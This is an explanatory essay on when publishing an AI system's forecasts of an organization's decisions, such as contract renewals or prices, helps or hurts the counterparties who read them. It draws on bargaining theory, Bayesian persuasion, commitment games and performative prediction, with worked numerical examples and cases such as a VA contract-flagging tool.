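# When Publishing an AI System's Forecasts of an Organization's Decisions Helps the Other Side

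## What does a forecast of an organization's decisions tell the people it deals with?

Organizations regularly forecast their own decisions, such as which bid they will probably accept, when they will replace a fleet, or where they will set a price or an interest rate. AI systems now make some of these forecasts, usually for the people who then decide, but sometimes other people see them too. Suppose a city's purchasing office uses an AI system that estimates a 90% chance that the city will renew a software contract, and the city posts the forecast online. The vendor's sales team reads it a week before naming a price for the next three years. The team had been preparing a discount because it thought a competitor might take the account, but the discount now looks unnecessary.

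The 90% figure is a *forecast of a decision*, a statement of how likely an organization is to make a given choice. It does not bind the organization to that choice. The figure is also *advisory AI output*, a forecast or recommendation that an AI system gives to people who then decide. The vendor still does not know the city's *limit price*, the worst price at which the city would make the deal. The forecast applies to renewal at roughly the price the system expected, so it may be inaccurate if the vendor asks for much more. But the vendor can infer that an office nearly certain to renew probably has some room to pay more.

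The vendor is a *counterparty*, someone who deals with the organization and can adjust to what it expects the organization to do. On price it is also an *adversary*, a counterparty whose gain is the organization's loss. Few counterparties are adversaries on every issue. This vendor and this city, for example, would both lose if the renewal fell through. *Leverage* is the extra payoff that a counterparty gets, at the organization's expense, from knowing the forecast. If the vendor would have asked for $500,000 without the forecast but asks for $540,000 after seeing it, and the city signs anyway, the leverage is $40,000.

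### Forecasts, promises and rules

A *commitment* is a public promise about future actions that is difficult or impossible to break. A forecast and a commitment can be worded almost identically. In January 2012 the committee that sets US interest rates stated that it expected to keep them exceptionally low until "late 2014". Campbell, Evans and colleagues pointed out in *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance* (2012) that the public could take this as either a prediction of what the committee would want to do if the economy stayed weak, or a promise to keep rates low even after conditions had improved. They call the first Delphic guidance and the second Odyssean guidance, after Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could not change his mind.

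Witmer and Jain (2026), in *Communicating the Future Direction of Policy*, a Bank of Canada staff paper, report that some observers during the pandemic took the Bank's commitment to low rates as unconditional and did not expect the increases that came when inflation accelerated. AI may add to this confusion. Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, suggests that an AI system's announcement could be more credible than a human executive's, because others think the system is less likely to depart from its rules. Gans is speculating about AI systems that run a company's strategy. A vendor would be wrong to place the same trust in an advisory system, because the people it advises can ignore it.

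A *decision rule*, which central banks call a reaction function, specifies what an organization will choose in each circumstance. Campbell and colleagues discuss a proposal by one of them, Charles Evans, under which the Federal Reserve would begin raising rates from zero if unemployment fell below 7% or expected inflation rose above 3%. Someone who knows such a rule can forecast the central bank's decision in any state of the economy, including states the bank does not expect. Witmer and Jain therefore think the rule may be more useful than the bank's forecast to people whose economic outlook differs from the bank's.

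### What gets published, and by whom

An organization that uses an AI system could release the output, the model or the inputs. A 2025 case at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) involved all three. ProPublica (2025) reported that Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer working for the Department of Government Efficiency, built an AI tool that flagged more than 2,000 VA contracts as "munchable", meaning fit to cancel. VA employees then decided what to cancel. The output was the list of flagged contracts. An off-the-shelf language model served as the model, together with Lavingia's code and prompts, which he posted publicly. The inputs were the first 10,000 characters of each contract, as ProPublica found by examining the code.

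The list would show a contractor whether its contract is in danger, but little about why. The prompts would show the criteria, such as sparing work that directly supported patient care and flagging work that VA staff could easily do themselves. A contractor also has its own contract, which is the relevant input, so with the prompts and a similar model it could run the script and get something close to its own line of the list. Publishing a model can therefore amount to publishing its output, at least for people who have the inputs. This holds only if the organization publishes the model it uses. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) examines the case where it publishes a different one, so that people adapt to one set of criteria while another determines their outcomes.

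Someone other than the organization can publish a forecast of its decisions. Lavingia posted the code, and he says Elon Musk, who then ran the department he worked for, approved this, but ProPublica got the list of flagged contracts from a source. An outsider can also build a forecast from scratch. Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026), in *Mimicking Finance*, trained a fairly simple AI model on the past holdings of 1,706 US mutual funds, along with market data, to predict whether each fund would buy, sell or hold each stock in the next quarter. The model was right 71% of the time, against 52% for a method that always guessed the manager's most common past action. The funds had no part in producing these forecasts and could not have withheld them. An organization's own forecast can use information that outsiders lack, such as draft budgets and internal emails, so readers will often learn more from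 it.

### Four ways to use a forecast

The vendor in the opening case uses the forecast to set a different price. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, tested how much a seller could learn about a buyer's limit price, the most the buyer would pay, from conversation with the buyer's AI agent. Each agent shopped for headphones for a consumer whom the researchers had described in words, without a dollar figure, to represent a limit price between $50 and $500. A separate AI system read the transcripts and estimated that price. Its estimates rose by about a dollar for every dollar of the intended limit, with an average error of $48. When the researchers gave the agent an exact budget and told it to keep the number secret, the estimates rose by only 21 cents per dollar. A city buying software is very different from an invented headphone shopper, but the seller has the same interest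 in knowing the limit price. Bargaining theory predicts that a party who knows both limit prices can take more of the gains from a deal when the other party knows only its own, and *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) builds its tests of AI bargaining around that prediction.

A forecast can also help a reader decide whether to compete at all. For a rival software company that sees the same 90% forecast, preparing a serious bid takes staff time, demonstrations and legal review, and a one-in-ten chance may not justify the cost. If the rival doesn't bid, the city faces a single vendor who knows that it is the favorite. This second harm to the city may be worse than the first, because a competing bid was its best protection against a high price.

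A forecast of an organization's trades lets other traders buy or sell before it does. Many pension funds keep a fixed mix of assets, commonly 60% stocks and 40% bonds, so after stocks rise they must sell some. Harvey, Mazzoleni and Melone (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing*, estimate that this predictable trading costs investors about $16 billion a year. When their measure of pressure to sell stocks was one standard deviation above normal, stock returns over the next day were about 0.17 percentage points lower, and the effect faded almost entirely within two weeks. They also simulated a trader who acted on the same signals between 1997 and 2023 and made a strong profit for the risk taken. The $16 billion is a rough estimate of the cost of moving prices, not of what such traders earn. Traders can predict these trades even if no fund publishes a forecast, because, as Harvey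 explained on the CFA Institute blog, most funds are open about their rebalancing policies, which makes their trades public knowledge well in advance.

The remaining use is *gaming*, which means changing what a model measures to get a better decision without changing what the decision maker cares about. A VA contractor who had studied Lavingia's prompts could put the phrase "direct patient care" on the first page of its next contract without changing its work. Lavingia told ProPublica that he got a couple of messages from contractors who had seen the code and wanted to keep their contracts or learn why they had lost them. Those inquiries were not gaming, and ProPublica reported no contractor who rewrote a document to suit the prompt. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) warns against accepting an organization's claims about gaming at face value, because they can also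 shield the organization from scrutiny.

### How publication can help the organization

Each of these uses can also help the organization. Whether rivals bid depends on what they believed before they saw the forecast. If everyone in the industry had assumed the incumbent vendor was certain to keep the contract, a published forecast of 90% would mildly encourage rivals, and one of 60% could bring in several companies that had not planned to bid. The city would then get a better price because the forecast was public.

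A forecast can also reduce bidders' fear of overpaying. Suppose a city is selling an old bus depot and nobody is sure how contaminated the soil is. The highest bidder will tend to be whoever is most optimistic about the soil, so experienced bidders offer less than they think the site is worth. If the city publishes a forecast that it would very probably turn down anything under $4 million, that figure reflects some of the judgment of staff who have seen the soil reports. Bidders who find the forecast credible have less reason to hold back, and the city may gain more from their higher bids than it loses by revealing roughly what it would accept.

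A forecast can also help the other side plan. *How mechanism design theory helps optimize Amazon-vendor collaboration* describes how Amazon decides how many goods it wants, when and where, while each vendor decides how much of the order to fill. A vendor may be able to ship to one warehouse far more cheaply than to another, but Amazon's orders do not take that into account. The vendor does not know Amazon's demand patterns or onward shipping costs, so neither can find the cheapest plan alone. A forecast of Amazon's orders would give the vendor some of the information it lacks, and the savings could leave both better off. Campbell and colleagues similarly presume that Delphic guidance helps the economy by reducing other people's uncertainty.

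Secrecy is not always the safer choice, even when the concern is gaming. The VA tool flagged a contract for maintaining ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, after failing to extract any information about the contract. A contractor who saw that result could correct the error by explaining what the lifts were for, which would benefit the VA. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) finds, in a theoretical model of people who adapt to an algorithm's criteria, that full opacity is not always in the interest of the system's owner.

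*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of these opposing effects with AI. It had AI agents from ten models trade with one another under different disclosure policies. In some runs the agents got only coarse information about the other side, such as a ranking of buyers by how much they valued the goods. In others they learned everyone's exact values and costs. In auctions with three buyers and three sellers, exact information led sellers in all ten models to ask for more, and buyers in nine to offer less relative to what the goods were worth to them. Many deals that would have helped both sides then failed. With Claude Opus 5.5, the agents captured 94.6% of the possible gains under coarse information and 64.1% under exact information.

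The results were different in other settings. When agents swapped two kinds of goods, full information raised the gains for Claude Sonnet 5 from 72.1% to 85.6% of the maximum but lowered them for GPT-6 Sol from 97.7% to 90.8%. With ten kinds of goods, where good swaps are harder to find, full information helped nine of the ten models. Erdogan and colleagues distinguish between using information to discover a valuable deal and using it to capture a larger share of one. That distinction seems to me the right way to think about the city's forecast too.

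### Why most of the evidence comes from substitutes

Few studies follow what happens after an organization publishes an AI forecast of its own decisions. Erdogan and colleagues come close, but their agents received true limit prices, whereas a vendor reading a forecast gets a probability that may be wrong. In the main experiments, both sides also got the same information, and the markets were artificial. They call for studies with real-world data and deployed agents. The VA case is real, but ProPublica reported on the tool's errors and a few contractors' messages, not on whether contractors changed their prices or bids.

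Three older practices provide some evidence. In each, an organization wrote down what it expected or how it would judge. People with money at stake could read this in some places or periods but not in others, so researchers can compare cases with and without access.

An *engineer's estimate* is a public buyer's own forecast of what a construction project should cost. Bidders who see it are in much the same position as the software vendor. But it forecasts only a cost, so bidders still have to guess how far above it the buyer would go. An AI forecast of the decision itself could reveal more, so studies of engineer's estimates may understate the leverage such a forecast gives the other side.

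A *rate path*, a central bank's published forecast of its own future interest rate, does forecast a decision. A central bank often publishes one so that traders will act early on what it expects to do, because their trades carry its policy into longer-term interest rates. The city, by contrast, gains nothing when its vendor acts early. The Bank of Canada's internal staff forecasts are closer to advisory AI output, since staff prepare them and a separate Governing Council decides. In January 2015 the staff projection contained no rate cut, but the Council cut rates anyway. Witmer and Jain found that these forecasts had little power to predict rate changes more than two quarters ahead. The Bank releases them after five years, when traders can no longer profit from them.

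Regulators' models are the closest comparison for the risk of gaming. In a bank stress test, a regulator uses models to estimate how much a bank would lose in a severe recession. The result can affect how much capital the bank must hold, so banks have a strong reason to study the models. There is less reason to study an AI system whose output is advisory, because people may overrule it. A language model working from a loosely worded prompt may also be harder to predict than a statistical formula. The VA tool marked every field of the ceiling-lift contract "not found" but still flagged it, so a contractor who had read only the prompt could easily have guessed wrong about the result for its own contract.

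## When does the other side gain from knowing what an organization will probably do?

Pure conflict is the simplest case, because whatever one side gains the other loses. Suppose a guard can protect one of two sites and picks by tossing a coin. An intruder who chooses a site without any information finds the unguarded one half the time. Now suppose the intruder gets a forecast of which site the guard will protect. Its *forecast accuracy*, q, is the probability that it names the site the guard actually chooses. The intruder goes to the other site and succeeds with probability q, so the forecast raises the intruder's chance of success by q − 1/2 and lowers the guard's by the same amount. A forecast with 50% accuracy gives the intruder no advantage. At 70% the intruder succeeds seven times out of ten, and at 100% the intruder always succeeds.

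The 1/2 in this formula is the intruder's success rate from guessing, and it differs from game to game. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) define the value of knowing the other side's choice as the payoff from the best reply to each possible choice, minus the payoff from the best single action chosen blind. One of their examples is a number-guessing game. If the number lies between 1 and 100, blind guessing works 1% of the time, so a forecast that is right 60% of the time adds 59 percentage points, compared with 10 in the guard game. By the same measure, Cohen, Lu and Nguyen's AI model of mutual funds' trades adds 19 points over a crude guess. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer also prove that in every zero-sum game, where one side's gain always equals the other's loss, the option of learning the opponent's move never hurts the learner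 or helps the opponent.

Knowing that a guard decides by tossing a coin doesn't help an intruder, who needs to know how the coin landed. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a robot that plays rock-paper-scissors using its own random number generator. An opponent who learns that the robot plays each move a third of the time gains nothing, while one who can predict the actual draw wins every game. Outsiders who run a copy of an AI system whose answers vary from run to run may likewise learn only the odds. But most organizations don't decide at random. Whether a city renews a contract depends on its budget and its opinion of the vendor, and a forecast based on those facts can do much better than chance.

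Guards can lose less from a leak if they know in advance what will leak. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four sites and two guards. Without a leak, the guards' best plan covers sites 1 and 2 two-thirds of the time each and sites 3 and 4 one-third of the time each, for an expected payoff of 0. Now suppose the attacker can see whether site 1 has a guard. If the guards always cover either sites 1 and 2 or sites 3 and 4, the attacker can work out where both guards are, and the guards' payoff falls to −4/3. Their best response is to guard site 1 all the time, so that looking at it tells the attacker nothing, and to move the second guard unpredictably among the other three sites. This raises their payoff to −1/3.

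### One supplier, one offer

Bargaining adds a shared interest in reaching a deal. Suppose a supplier with no costs makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a buyer. The buyer's limit price is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and the buyer accepts any price up to its limit. It accepts a price of p with probability (100 − p)/100, so the supplier expects to earn p(100 − p)/100. This is highest at a price of $50, which the buyer accepts half the time, giving the supplier an expected $25. Buyers who accept have an average limit of $75, so they gain $25 on average, and the buyer's expected gain before the offer is $12.50. If every deal went through, the two sides together would gain $50 on average. They gain only $37.50 because a price of $50 shuts out every buyer with a lower limit.

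If the supplier gets an exact forecast of the limit price, it charges exactly that. Every deal goes through, the supplier earns $50 on average, and the buyer gains nothing. Half of the supplier's extra $25 comes from deals that would otherwise have failed. The other $12.50 is leverage, because the buyer would otherwise have kept it.

If the supplier learns only whether the limit is in the lower or the upper half of the range, both sides do better than with no forecast. Publishing a range or category instead of the exact forecast is called *coarse disclosure*. For the lower half, the supplier's best price is $25, which the buyer accepts half the time, so the supplier expects $12.50 and the buyer $6.25. For the upper half, the best price is $50, which every such buyer accepts, so the supplier gets $50 and the buyer gains $25 on average. The halves are equally likely, so overall the supplier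 expects $31.25 and the buyer $15.625.

They both gain because the forecast changes the price only for buyers the supplier was shutting out. A buyer with a limit of $80 pays $50 either way. A buyer with a limit of $40 used to get no deal and now pays $25. Finer categories do not have this effect, as the next row of the table shows.

| What the supplier learns | Supplier expects | Buyer expects | Deals that go through |
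|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $25.00 | $12.50 | 50% |
| Which half of the range | $31.25 | $15.63 | 75% |
| Which quarter of the range | $39.06 | $10.16 | 87.5% |
| The exact limit price | $50.00 | $0.00 | 100% |

If the supplier learns which quarter the buyer's limit falls in, it charges $75 to any buyer whose limit is above $75, up from $50. If the supplier learns only whether the limit is above or below some cutoff, the buyer gains on average from any cutoff below $60 and loses from any cutoff between $60 and $100. A procurement office that publishes "budget above $75" therefore hurts itself, even though the statement is vague.

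Mistakes in AI forecasts protect the buyer less than one might expect. Suppose the forecast gives the buyer's exact limit price half the time and a random number between 0 and 100 the other half. The supplier does best by charging the forecast price when it is at least about $13 and charging $50 otherwise. On average, the supplier then earns about $34 and the buyer gains $6.25, half of what it would gain with no forecast. A supplier that trusted the forecast completely would always charge the forecast price. It would earn only about 80 cents less on average, and the buyer would gain $8.33, which is still less than with no forecast. A quarter of the deals would fail under this pricing.

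In this example, better information always leads to more deals because the buyer accepts any price up to its limit, even one that leaves it almost no gain. Real buyers may refuse such an offer out of annoyance, bring in another supplier, or hold out for a larger share, as the AI agents in Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues' auctions did. So the example is better evidence about who gains than about how many deals get made.

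### How far a vague forecast can favor the buyer

Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2015), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, worked out every way that information about the buyer can divide the gains from trade when one seller sets the price. They found only three limits: the buyer's gain cannot fall below zero, the seller cannot earn less than it would with no information, and their combined gain cannot exceed what they would get if every worthwhile deal went through. Each division within those limits results from some way of sorting buyers into groups. In the example above, the supplier must get at least $25 and the total cannot exceed $50, so the buyer could expect as much as $25. That is twice what it gets with no forecast and well above the $15.63 it gets from splitting the range in half.

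A smaller example shows how the buyer can get this much. Suppose the buyer's limit is either $40 or $100, with equal odds. Without more information, the supplier charges $100, because that brings in $50 on average, compared with a certain $40, and the buyer gains nothing. Now suppose the buyer publishes a label, "tight budget" or "ample budget", under a rule the supplier knows. The buyer uses "tight" whenever its limit is $40 and in 60% of the cases where its limit is $100. When the supplier sees "tight", there is a 37.5% chance that the limit is $100, so charging $100 would bring in only $37.50 on average. The supplier therefore charges $40 when it sees "tight" and $100 when it sees "ample". The buyer's expected gain rises from zero to $18, and the supplier's expected revenue rises from $50 to $52.

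If the buyer used "tight" for two-thirds of its $100 cases, the supplier would be indifferent between the two prices. The buyer would expect to gain $20 if the supplier chose the low price and nothing if it chose the high one. *The Limits of Price Discrimination with a Bayesian Seller* (2026) notes that, in general, a grouping that is best for the buyer can give it either the most possible or nothing, depending on how the seller breaks ties. A cautious buyer would therefore choose a grouping that offers less than the theoretical maximum.

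The supplier never loses from seeing the label because it can always ignore it, a fact that *Good Data and Bad Data* (2025) uses in its proofs. The same paper shows that in some markets even a small amount of information lowers a weighted total of the two sides' gains. Kuwahara (2026), in *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'*, found an error in one of Bergemann, Brooks and Morris's supporting claims but confirmed the three limits. Tekdir (2026), in *The Limits of Price Discrimination When the Market Is Unknown*, finds that if only the highest possible limit price is fixed, a buyer can gain at most that price divided by e, or about $37 when the price is $100. The buyer can reach this maximum without disclosure. A buyer's gain may therefore depend more on what sellers already believe about its budget than on anything it publishes.

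The buyer gains from deliberately mixing the $100 cases with the $40 cases. An accurate AI forecast, published unaltered, does not favor the buyer in this way because it would separate those cases as well as possible.

### When it pays to be predictable

The buyer in the first bargaining example gained nothing when the supplier knew its limit price. It could have kept almost all the gains from the deal by publicly and irrevocably committing to refuse any price above $1, since a supplier with no costs would rather have $1 than nothing. In both cases the supplier knows exactly what the buyer will do, but in the second the buyer chose its behavior with the supplier's reaction in mind and cannot go back on it.

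Economists call this the first mover's advantage and trace it to Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 analysis of two companies choosing how much to produce. In *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, Huck and Müller (1998) ran an experiment on a small version of his model, with these payoffs in German marks, the leader's first.

| | Follower produces little | Follower produces a moderate amount |
|---|---|---|
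| Leader produces a lot | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader produces a moderate amount | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

If the follower can see the leader's choice, it will respond to high production by producing little, because that earns it 2.40 instead of 0.80. It will respond to moderate production by also producing a moderate amount. The leader therefore produces a lot and earns 4.80. If the follower cannot see the choice, the leader earns more from moderate production whatever the follower does. The follower knows this and also produces a moderate amount, so the leader earns 3.20. Being observed raises the leader's payoff by 1.60 and lowers the follower's by 2.40.

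A forecast would not give the leader this advantage. Suppose the leader published a forecast that it would probably produce a lot. If the follower believed the forecast and produced little, the leader would want to switch to moderate production and get 6.40, so the follower has no reason to believe the forecast. An organization that handed the decision to an AI system might have the advantage if it could prove that nobody would overrule the system, but an organization that only takes the system's advice would not.

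Even a real commitment may be worth less than it seems if the other side sees it imperfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that the slightest noise destroys the first mover's advantage. If the follower's report of the leader's choice is wrong 1% of the time, a follower who is sure that the leader will produce a lot will dismiss any contrary report as an error and produce little anyway. But a leader who expects the follower to ignore the report does better with moderate production. The only stable outcome in which neither side randomizes is therefore the one that would occur if the follower had seen nothing, and it gives the leader no advantage. *The Fragility of Commitment* reaches a similar result without any noise, by assuming that looking at the leader's choice slightly reduces the follower's payoff.

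Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ruling out randomization. If the leader usually produces a lot but occasionally produces a moderate amount, a report of moderate production might be true, so the follower has a reason to pay attention to reports. They showed that a stable outcome of this kind always exists in Bagwell's game and gives the leader nearly the full first mover's advantage when the noise is small. In Huck and Müller's game with 10% noise, the leader produces a lot 90% of the time and expects a payoff of 4.60, compared with 4.80 under perfect observation and 3.20 under none. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, found that at least one outcome under perfect observation survives small noise with any number of players, except with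 special payoffs.

The experiment supported van Damme and Hurkens. Huck and Müller had economics students in Berlin play the game for money with no noise, 1% noise or 10% noise. With 1% noise, 19 of the 20 leaders chose high production in the fifth and last round. With 10% noise, 7 of 20 did so in the first round and 14 in the fifth. In another group, which played ten rounds with 10% noise, the number of leaders choosing high production rose from 3 of 11 to 9. Followers mostly trusted the report. When it showed high production, they responded with moderate production in only 16 of 212 cases. Readers of an AI forecast may be similarly trusting, but the experiment cannot show whether that trust would be justified. Its leaders had already made choices they could not change, and the reports were far more accurate than most forecasts of decisions not yet made.

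### When both sides gain

Sometimes an organization wants the reader to guess right. Suppose a supplier has to load a truck for one of two warehouses before the buyer has decided where it needs the goods. If the truck goes to the right one, each side saves $1,000. Without a forecast the supplier is right half the time, and with one it is right with probability q, so each side gains $1,000 × (q − 1/2) on average. The formula is the same as in the guard game, but here both sides gain. The buyer would want the forecast to be as exact as possible and the supplier to see it early.

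Predictability can also build trust. In the main example of Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, Alice could let a company's AI assistant manage her $100,000, for a profit of $50,000 that she and the company would split. She refuses because the company may have instructed the AI to steal the money, so neither side earns anything. If the company shares some of the AI's code, Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to find out what the AI will do. In one stable outcome, the company instructs the AI to cooperate 93% of the time, while Alice checks five times out of six and otherwise trusts it without checking. She then expects to gain $16,250 and the company $25,000, so the company gains more from its AI's predictability than she does.

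That result depends on Alice learning exactly what the AI will do. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues studied a similar game in which she learns only the odds, which is closer to what a percentage forecast gives its reader. In that game, checking no longer helps. Once Alice has paid for the check, she would rather go ahead than walk away even if the AI steals almost one time in six, so the company can have it steal that often. But at those odds she can't recover the cost of checking, so she doesn't check, and the deal collapses again. The researchers also found that learning the odds is enough for checking to help if checking is cheap and Alice can choose to trust the AI with less.

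Prediction can also hurt both sides. In another example from the 2023 paper, two people could start a business worth 100 to each. One of them would then put the profit in a password-protected account. If the other person could predict the password, the first person would never agree to the business. Suppliers and buyers have similar secrets, and a buyer that cannot keep its fallback plans private may decide not to negotiate.

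The economist Sandeep Baliga argues in Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security?* (2017) that unpredictability helps in poker, which is zero-sum, but that a government trying to influence another country needs that country to know how it will respond. He compares this to pay, which doesn't motivate employees if it has no connection to their work. Similarly, a decision rule such as "we renew if the system is up 99.9% of the time" gives a software vendor a reason to keep the system running. A forecast of a 90% chance of renewal can weaken that reason, because the vendor learns that the contract is nearly safe.

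### Why would anyone believe the forecast?

So far the reader has known how accurate the forecast is and has had no reason to suspect the organization of slanting it. But an organization that publishes its own forecasts could write whatever suits it. Economists call a statement *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nothing backs it up. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that a sensible reader can learn from such a statement only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and that the ranges get wider as the two sides' interests diverge.

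Suppose a buyer knows how many units it will order next year, between 0 and 100, and publishes a forecast. The supplier wants to build exactly enough capacity, but the buyer would like 10 units to spare. The supplier can't trust exact numbers, because if it did, the buyer would add 10 to each one. It can believe at most two messages, "under 30" and "over 30". After "under 30" it builds capacity for 15 units, and after "over 30" it builds capacity for 65. A buyer who will order exactly 30 wants capacity for 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so no buyer has a reason to send the wrong message. If the buyer wanted only 2 units to spare, the forecast could use five ranges. If it wanted more than 25, the supplier would do best to ignore the forecast and build capacity for 50.

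The way out is to commit to a disclosure policy before knowing the facts. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. Both start out thinking that the defendant has a 30% chance of being guilty, so without evidence the judge acquits. The prosecutor can commit to an investigation that gives an incriminating result for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Incriminating results then come up 60% of the time and are right half the time, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge knows the rule, is never deceived and does no worse than before, while the prosecutor's conviction rate rises from 0 to 60%. The buyer with the "tight budget" label uses the same method.

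This works only if the prosecutor and the buyer cannot change a result or label they dislike. Software may help, because an office could fix its forecasting and publication rule in code before it sets its budget and let outsiders check that it runs that code. If staff can see the output before deciding whether to post it, adjust the prompt or run the system again, the forecast is cheap talk again.

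Li and Zhu (2023), in *On the Price of Transparency*, compare a sender who announces its disclosure rule with one who keeps the rule private and leaves the reader to guess it. In their model the sender never does worse by announcing. In the capacity example, a buyer that commits to honest reporting gets exactly the capacity it orders and always ends up 10 units short of what it wanted. If it cannot commit, its average loss is the same as if it were always about 20 units away. When the two sides' interests are directly opposed, the sender does equally well under either policy, because a reader who knows that the sender wants to mislead will ignore a message that nothing backs up.

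Li and Zhu's result favors being open about the disclosure policy, which a city can do while keeping its forecasts to itself. It isn't an argument for publishing forecasts, because the sender chooses the rule and can announce "reveal nothing," as the guard in the first example would happily do.

### What decides who gains

The same forecast can both help and hurt an organization, because its interests may conflict with the other side's on some issues and align on others. Suppose a forecast that the city will renew its contract would lead the software vendor to assign engineers to the city's system early, saving the city $30,000, but also to ask for $40,000 more. Publishing the forecast would cost the city a net $10,000. If an option in the old contract had already fixed the price, the vendor could use the forecast only to plan its staffing, and the city would save $30,000.

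Whether a forecast helps the other side depends on which choices its readers can still make. Publishing a forecast of the winning bid is dangerous before sealed bids are due. It can't harm that auction once the bids are in, although bidders may still learn something for the next one. An organization can sometimes avoid the danger by settling the contested issue before it publishes. With many readers, it is harder to know which choices remain open, because each reader also reacts to what the others might do. Central banks face this problem whenever they publish a forecast.

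Precision helps the city on issues where it wants the vendor to guess right but hurts it on price, so the city can give more detail on some issues than on others. It could publish the exact month when it will move to the new system and either withhold its budget or give a budget range chosen with the vendor's likely price in mind. This works only if the vendor can't use the schedule to infer what the city would pay. A vendor who learns that the move is scheduled for March also learns that the city has little time to find someone else, and may hold out for a higher price.

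An organization that can commit to a decision may benefit when the other side can predict it. A buyer that can bind itself to a maximum price wants the supplier to know that price, while a buyer that can't would rather the supplier not know what it would pay. Regulators face a related choice when they decide whether to keep their models secret. Most users of advisory AI are like the second buyer, because the output reveals what they will probably do but doesn't stop them from giving way under pressure.

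## Can a forecast stay accurate once the people it affects have read it?

The examples so far treated a forecast's accuracy as fixed, but a reader's reaction can change the decision that the AI system was forecasting. Suppose a vendor charges a city $100,000 for a software contract if it sees no forecast. If it reads a forecast that the city will renew with probability f, it charges 100 + 50f, in thousands of dollars. The city's actual probability of renewing is 1.4 − price/200, with the price also in thousands, so at a price of 100 it renews 90% of the time. A forecast of 0.9 is therefore right as long as the city keeps it private. If the city publishes it and the vendor believes it, the vendor raises its price to 145 and the true chance of renewal falls to 67.5%, which makes the forecast wrong even though the AI system understood the city correctly.

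Publishing 67.5% instead would still be inaccurate, because the vendor would then charge 133.75 and the city would renew 73.1% of the time. A *self-consistent forecast* is one that is still correct after people have read it and reacted. Here, the forecast must equal the chance of renewal that it produces, so f = 1.4 − (100 + 50f)/200 = 0.9 − 0.25f, which gives f = 0.72. The vendor reads 72% and charges 136, and the city renews 72% of the time.

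The renewal formula describes a city whose limit price is equally likely to be anywhere from 80 to 280. If the vendor has no costs, we can therefore calculate what each side expects to gain.

| What the vendor reads | Price | True chance of renewal | City's expected gain | Vendor's expected revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 90% | 81.0 | 90.0 |
| 90% | 145 | 67.5% | 45.6 | 97.9 |
| 72% | 136 | 72% | 51.8 | 97.9 |

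The self-consistent forecast is exactly right, but publishing it leaves the city about $29,000 worse off than publishing nothing. Only about $8,000 of that goes to the vendor. The remaining $21,000 goes to nobody, because the higher price prevents some renewals that would have benefited both sides.

### The 1954 result

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible because people would act on them and change the result. Grunberg and Modigliani disputed this for prices in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), arguing that a correct public forecast can exist even when people react to it. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion that year for election forecasts, which can draw voters toward the predicted winner or toward the underdog.

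*Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), presents Simon's argument as a drawing exercise. The horizontal axis of a square is the published forecast, from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis is the true chance that results. The forecast is accurate at every point on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, where the two are equal. If the reaction curve runs from the left edge to the right edge without jumping or leaving the square, it has to touch the diagonal somewhere. In the contract example, the curve runs from 0.9 on the left to 0.65 on the right and crosses the diagonal at 0.72. These two conditions are enough: the outcome has limits and the reaction has no jumps. For several forecasts at once, the same conclusion follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology.

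Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that forecasting social events in public is hard mainly because forecasting them in private is hard. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that public forecasting is very demanding because the forecaster must know the entire reaction, including how far people will believe the forecast. If the vendor only half believed the city's system and charged 100 + 25f, where f is the published forecast, the self-consistent forecast would be 80%. A city that published 72%, expecting full belief, would be charged 118 and would renew 81% of the time. Nobody has much experience of how far vendors trust AI forecasts, so this problem matters more for AI than for an established human forecaster.

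Two later results qualify the 1954 theorem. Jordan found in *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) considers a forecaster who wants to minimize squared error and whose reader acts on the forecast. The best forecast fully corrects for the reader's reaction and is right on average if the forecaster knows that reaction exactly, but it is generally biased if the reaction is uncertain.

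### Reactions that jump

Suppose the vendor keeps its price at 100 for any forecast up to 80% and charges 145 for anything higher. The renewal rate is then 90% after any forecast up to 80% and 67.5% after any higher one. No forecast can match the resulting rate, because the rate drops at 80% from above the forecast to below it.

A plain yes-or-no forecast has the same problem, because there is nothing between yes and no. In the guard game, suppose the guard also reads the published forecast. If it names site A, the intruder heads for B, and the guard, anticipating this, goes to B as well. If it names B, both go to A, so the forecast is wrong either way. Published odds of 50% for each site would be accurate but wouldn't help the intruder.

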